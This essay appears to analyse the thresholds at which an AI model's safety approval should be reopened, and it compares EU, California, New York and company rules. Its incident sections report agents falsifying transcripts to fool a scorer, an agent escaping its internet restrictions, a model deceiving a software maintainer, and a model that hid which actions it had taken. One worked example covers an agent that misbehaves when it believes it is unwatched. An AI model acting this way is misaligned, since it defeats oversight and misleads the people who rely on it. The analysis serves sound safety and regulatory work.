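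| Threshold | Random failure | Shared flaw met by chance | Elicited failure | Strategic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failure rate | Good | Good while use stays the same | Poor | Poor |
| A number of reports | Fair | Fair, if users recognise the failure | Late | Poor |
| Expected harm over the remaining deployment | Good | Good once someone knows how common the trigger is | Depends on a guess about attackers | Depends on a guess about situations |
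| One event of stated severity | Many false alarms, unless such events should be very rare | Good, but after the harm | Good, but after the harm | Good, but after the harm |
| A failure reproduced on demand, at a stated success rate and effort | Nothing to reproduce | Good | Good | Good if testers can recreate the situation |
| A premise of the safety case shown false | Only if the premise is a rate | Good | Good | Good if the safety case has a premise about it |

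### Rates, reports and expected harm

A failure rate is still the best threshold for ordinary errors in stable use. Suppose an agent handles ten million sessions a month, and its safety case allows one mistaken deletion per million sessions. The developer should then expect ten deletions a month. If the case is reopened whenever a month has 16 or more, chance alone will reopen it in about one month in 20. If the true rate doubles, there is an 84 percent chance of reopening it in any given month. The other five thresholds are worse for these errors, because scattered errors have no common trigger to reproduce and no single error is alarming.

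The same threshold becomes much weaker if the mix of sessions changes. If the developer adds a free chat service with 90 million harmless sessions a month, the agent can delete ten times as many files before the rate per session reaches the limit. The developer therefore has to count only the sessions in which the agent could have deleted something.

It also has to estimate how many failures it missed. One way is to run two separate monitors. Suppose the first finds eight deletions, the second finds six, and four appear in both sets. The first monitor caught four of the second's six, or two-thirds, so its eight are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 12. Two monitors built on the same model will tend to miss the same deletions, which makes this estimate too low. Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*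 (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute.

Counting reports is easier because it doesn't require knowing the exposure, but people have to agree on what to report. As of July 2025 there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That article includes near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't. A company that counts near misses will have many more reports than one that doesn't, even if their models are equally safe.

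False alarms are common too. If a kind of failure draws one unrelated report a month on average, three or more will arrive in about 8 percent of months. A regulator watching 100 such kinds of failure with a threshold of three would get about eight false alarms a month. One jailbreak copied by 1,000 people can also produce 1,000 reports of a single flaw. Other flaws may draw too few reports because users like them, as many of the users who should have reported the flattering version of GPT-4o did. The number of reports is a reasonable basis for deciding when to start reading them, as it is for medicines, but a poor reason by itself to reopen an approval.

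Expected harm over the remaining deployment is the quantity that the FAA's method calculates for airliners. For an AI model,

expected harm = failures per session × sessions remaining × chance that a failure causes harm × size of the harm

Unlike a failure rate, this threshold takes scale into account. A rate of one failure in ten million sessions means three more failures for a model with 30 million sessions left, and 3,000 for a model with 30 billion left.

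Companies replace their models every few months, but a replacement may inherit the flaw, so the number of remaining sessions is harder to estimate than it looks. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and hopes to train later models from the same base, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If a flaw lies in the base model, the exposure should include sessions with later models built on it.

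For elicited and strategic failures, the first factor in the formula is a guess, but investigators can still use the formula to compare remedies once they know the cause.

### What a single case can show

A threshold of one severe event works as a rate threshold when such events should almost never happen. If the predicted rate in the safety case is one event in 20 years across all copies, the chance of one in the first year is about 5 percent, so an early event is decent evidence that the prediction was wrong. If the predicted rate is ten a year, a product that performs exactly as approved will reach the threshold about every five weeks.

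The answer to the complaint about false alarms is therefore to count only events so severe that the safety case predicts almost none. Aviation does this for its worst category of failure. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of an acceptable failure rate so low that nobody expects the failure in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. One such failure directly contradicts the approval. But by then somebody has already been harmed, so this threshold works best as a last resort. In practice, it mainly needs a definition of severity that the developer can't reinterpret afterwards.

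A failure that testers can reproduce on demand can give warning before anyone is hurt. But testers can make almost any model fail, so the reopening threshold has to account for how severe the failure is and how much effort it takes to cause, as the FDA's guidance for medical devices does. It also has to account for whether the approval had already assumed the failure.

Suppose an expert takes six hours to find a jailbreak that gives reliable help with cyberattacks. If the safety case was based on the claim that this would take at least 100 hours, reviewers have to reopen it. If it was based on the assumption that experts would succeed within a day, and that monitoring and account bans would limit the damage, reviewers had already accepted such a jailbreak and should check the monitoring and bans instead.

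The success rate also needs a definition. One workable rule is at least three failures in ten attempts, each with a fresh copy. An input that triggers a failure half the time passes this test about 95 percent of the time, and one that triggers a failure 1 percent of the time passes only about once in 9,000 tests. But an automated search may try 10,000 such weak inputs, and the chance that at least one passes by luck is then about two in three. Testers should therefore run any input that passes through ten new attempts before they count it.

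This threshold would miss both a random slip and a strategic failure whose circumstances testers can't recreate. Testers have to record how many attempts they made, how many hours they worked and what kind of access they had.

The last threshold in the table applies to the safety case itself. Bloomfield and Rushby trace every modern aircraft accident, including the 737 Max crashes, to flaws in the safety requirements or in the hazard analysis behind them. If most serious failures in such a careful industry come from false or missing premises, monitoring the premises directly makes sense.

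This threshold could also trip too often, because a long safety case will always contain something slightly wrong. Reviewers can remove the false premise, and if the conclusion still follows, a correction is enough.

A developer might try to avoid the threshold by making only vague claims, such as that the model is "robust", but vague claims also make approval harder to win. Reviewers should accept only premises that a specified observation could show to be false, and someone then has to make those observations throughout the deployment.

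A missing premise is harder to handle. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise with no permitted solution, so no written premise about such exercises could have turned out false in July. One remedy is to add the premise that the safety case covers every serious route to harm. A severe failure by a route the safety case doesn't mention would then show that premise to be false.

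### The rules in Europe, California and New York

The developer of a general-purpose AI model decides whether it is safe enough, and no government approves such models in the way that the FAA approves aircraft. Current rules mostly require the developer to justify that decision, revisit it and report certain events.

The European Union's rules come closest to a reopening threshold. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

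The developer must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the listed conditions has come true.
- The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed, for instance through further training or new tools.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
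- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

The fourth ground is a single event, and the others are ways a premise can become false. None of them includes a rate or a number of reports. The reference to similar models is sensible because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

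An update includes a new assessment of the risks. If they are no longer acceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. When the developer plans a change that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. After an incident, it only has to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

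The developer judges whether the grounds are reasonable, which is the weak point. The Code also lets the developer express a risk as a score such as "moderate", which can't be multiplied by a number of sessions to get an expected harm. Since 2 August 2026, though, the European Commission has been able to demand information and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

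The Code sets separate reporting deadlines for serious incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must also provide a root cause analysis, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed.

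California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI rules, defines four kinds of critical incident. Two involve death or injury, after a theft of the weights or a loss of control. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident.

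The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Of the four kinds, only this one can apply before anyone has been harmed.

The exception for tests addresses a real objection to single-event thresholds. Companies that search harder for deception will find more of it, so penalising every finding would reward companies for not looking. But with the exception, a model could deceive its developer in every test for deception without triggering this clause. It would be better to let test results reopen the approval without penalising the company for finding them, and to require a minimum amount of testing so that no company can avoid a review by testing less. The Code does some of this. It states that reporting an incident is not an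 admission of wrongdoing, requires developers to give outside evaluators access, and lets them delay publication of the findings beyond 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

California's deception clause covers only deception of the developer, so it probably wouldn't apply to a 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 invented several people to deceive the maintainer of a software project. The attack on Hugging Face the same year is a closer case. Some of the agents falsified transcripts to fool an automatic scorer, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether fooling a scorer subverts the developer's monitoring.

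New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions but allows only 72 hours, according to the State Senate's bill text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one did. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

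California and New York both require large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must describe "any criteria that trigger updates", so a company is free to have none. Both states will also publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to them, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. The required reports contain a date, a description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it happened during internal use. They don't include how much the model was used, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the summaries.

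### What the companies' own frameworks respond to

The companies' frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a Critical level for cybersecurity capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are also built mainly around capability levels. Lee and colleagues observe that regulators and developers increasingly use such numbers, including computing power, capability scores and safety scores, as proxies for acceptable safety.

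A model can cross a capability threshold without having failed. If the safety case relied on the model being too weak to cause a certain harm, crossing the threshold shows that this premise is false, and the approval needs review. The crossing may matter much less if the safety case relied on filters or on the model's good conduct. A bigger gap is that a model can behave far worse than expected with no change in its capabilities, so the threshold would not trigger a review.

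Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has added conditions that depend on behaviour. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. If a team succeeds, it will have reproduced a failure on demand and disproved an assumption about containment.

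OpenAI also stops work automatically if a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Research jobs must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. A single-event trigger makes sense here because training is supposed to involve no contact with the internet, and a false alarm wastes some computing time but doesn't force OpenAI to withdraw a product.

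OpenAI has since proposed that companies agree on shared capability limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the main measure would be perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. That would be a premise in the sense used here, and a more useful one than perplexity, because researchers can test it by hiding known misbehaviour among ordinary sessions and measuring how much the monitors catch.

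The next table sorts the main triggers by the kind of threshold each one resembles.

| Trigger | Consequence | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: grounds to doubt the explanation in the Model Report | New risk assessment and updated report | False premise, or one event |
| EU Code: serious incident | Report within 2 to 15 days | One event of stated severity |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | One event of stated severity |
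| RAISE Act, from 2027: the same incidents | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | One event of stated severity |
| Company frameworks: a capability level | Stronger safeguards | False premise, if the approval relied on the model's weakness |
| OpenAI: a model in training reaches the internet | Automatic stop | One event, whatever the harm |

No trigger in this table is based on a failure rate or a number of reports, so a developer could let ordinary errors double without setting off any of them. Businesses that depend on a model for routine work would have to set their own rate thresholds.

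### What prompted the pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced its first training pause of the year in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's stronger safeguards to two developments, the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, links the pause itself to the finding about Astra. Both an event and a test result therefore seem to have prompted the August decision.

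A much smaller event led to the September pause. According to the Journal report that thezvi quotes, one agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. The harm alone would not meet any severity threshold. But the event showed that the agents could reach the internet from an environment meant to prevent it, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. That decision fits the false-premise threshold better than any other.

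InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of incidents, not just the query. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that in the same week the Australian government disclosed a June intrusion by an OpenAI agent into a health statistics portal, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. Nobody has described a specific number of reports at which OpenAI would pause, though the pause could be read as a response to such a threshold.

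In a separate case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result. Its head of safety systems told the Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The model had never been public, so OpenAI was refusing an approval rather than reopening one. The same comparison would work for a model already in use, and it needs no field data because both models can be given the same tests.

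The companies' stated reasons may be incomplete. Sam Altman described the shelving as a normal part of business, since users would not have liked the model. According to InfoCom, Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to any incident.

In a milder incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic said it was changing the model's training, and the timeline lists no pause or withdrawal.

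None of the stated reasons for these decisions was a failure rate in ordinary use. A single break-in at a real company was enough to require an explanation, though the rate at which Anthropic found break-ins among its test runs might seem tolerable for a minor error.

### Solving the ten-million-session case

Suppose the one harmful action in ten million sessions was deleting a customer's database. In California, this would not be a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Under the EU's Code, it could count as serious harm to property, which the developer would have to report within 15 days. Neither rule determines whether the approval should stand.

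Before any investigation, the reviewers can write down how likely each explanation seems and how many further deletions it would imply in the next ten million sessions. The figures below are invented:

| Explanation | Initial probability | Further deletions expected | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | 70 percent | 1 | 0.7 |
| Shared flaw met by chance | 20 percent | 30 | 6 |
| Elicited failure | 9 percent | 1,000 | 90 |
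| Strategic failure | 1 percent | 300 | 3 |

The total is about 100 further deletions, 90 of which come from an explanation that the reviewers consider unlikely. That would probably exceed a threshold for expected harm even though the most likely explanation is harmless, and the result depends heavily on the guess of 9 percent.

Replaying the session 20 times would improve this guess considerably. A random slip might recur in 1 percent of replays, in which case the chance of seeing no deletions in 20 replays is 82 percent. If the cause is still present in the session and produces a deletion in at least 30 percent of replays, that chance is below 1 in 1,000. After 20 replays without a deletion, the expected number of further deletions falls from about 100 to about one.

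The replays have to start at the beginning of the session as well as just before the deletion. An agent that has already misread a name may repeat the mistake from its own notes every time, and a random slip would then look like a stable tendency. If the deletion does recur, investigators change one feature of the session at a time, as in the replays of the Mythos 5 incidents. What they find determines which threshold applies:

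| Explanation | Observation that supports it | Exposure that counts | Threshold met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | The deletion almost never recurs | All sessions in which the agent could delete data | None, if the approval allowed for this rate |
| Shared flaw met by chance | It recurs only with an unusual file format | Sessions with that format | Reproduced on demand; possibly expected harm |
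| Elicited failure | It recurs only with an attacker's wording, which also works in other sessions | Attempts by people who have the wording | Reproduced on demand, if the approval had not assumed it |
| Strategic failure | It recurs when nobody seems to be watching, and mostly stops when somebody is | Sessions that look unwatched to the agent | False premise |

The last column omits the threshold of one event of stated severity because it applies equally in every row. Losing a database does the customer the same harm whatever the cause.

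If the failure was random, the approval can probably stand. Suppose the agent could have deleted data in each of the ten million sessions, and the safety case allowed one deletion per million. The expected number at that rate was ten, and the chance of seeing one or none was only about 1 in 2,000. Such a good record should make the reviewers check whether the monitors are missing deletions. If the safety case allowed only one deletion per 100 million sessions, the chance of at least one by now was still about 10 percent, so a single deletion is weak evidence against the safety case. The chance of two or more was about 0.5 percent, so a second deletion would be a good reason to reopen the approval.

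For a shared flaw, investigators search the logs for the file format. Suppose they find it in three sessions, and replays show that the agent deletes the database 30 percent of the time when it encounters the format. One deletion in three sessions is consistent with that rate. If a large customer adopts the format for 1,000 sessions a day, the agent will make about 300 deletions a day. Reviewers should reopen the approval now, but they can probably keep it in force if they exclude the format until the developer has fixed the flaw.

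If someone elicited the failure, the effort it took may be consistent with the safety case. Suppose the safety case assumed that an attack would take at least two weeks and that the developer would block it within two days. An attack that took a month doesn't contradict the first assumption, so the approval now depends on the second. If 100 people a day use the attacker's wording and it works half the time, it causes 100 deletions in two days and 1,500 in thirty. Reviewers should reopen the approval if the developer misses the two-day deadline or if small changes to the wording get past the block.

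A strategic explanation needs the most careful test. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 60 of 100 replays, but in only 5 of 100 when it is given a note that an engineer reads every command. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the note might only have reminded the agent to be careful. Investigators should therefore run another 100 replays with a note that asks for care and doesn't mention an engineer. If the agent still deletes the database in about 60 of these, it changed its behaviour in the earlier test because it was told it was being watched.

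The safety case must then be reopened, even if there was only one deletion in ten million sessions and the customer had a backup. The safety case's tests were meant to predict how the agent behaves in use, but the agent has been shown to behave differently when it believes someone is watching. If only 200 of the ten million sessions looked unwatched to the agent, the relevant rate is one deletion in 200, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 in 7,900 to 1 in 36. During the review, the developer can have every command checked before it runs, which protects customers whether or not the agent knows about the checks.

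All of this requires the developer to have kept the exact version of the model, the full context and the results from the agent's tools. The EU's Code requires signatories to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but doesn't specifically require that anyone be able to replay them. If the developer can't replay the session, the reviewers have only their initial guess of about 100 further deletions, and they should reopen the approval. Otherwise, a developer could protect its approval by keeping poor records.
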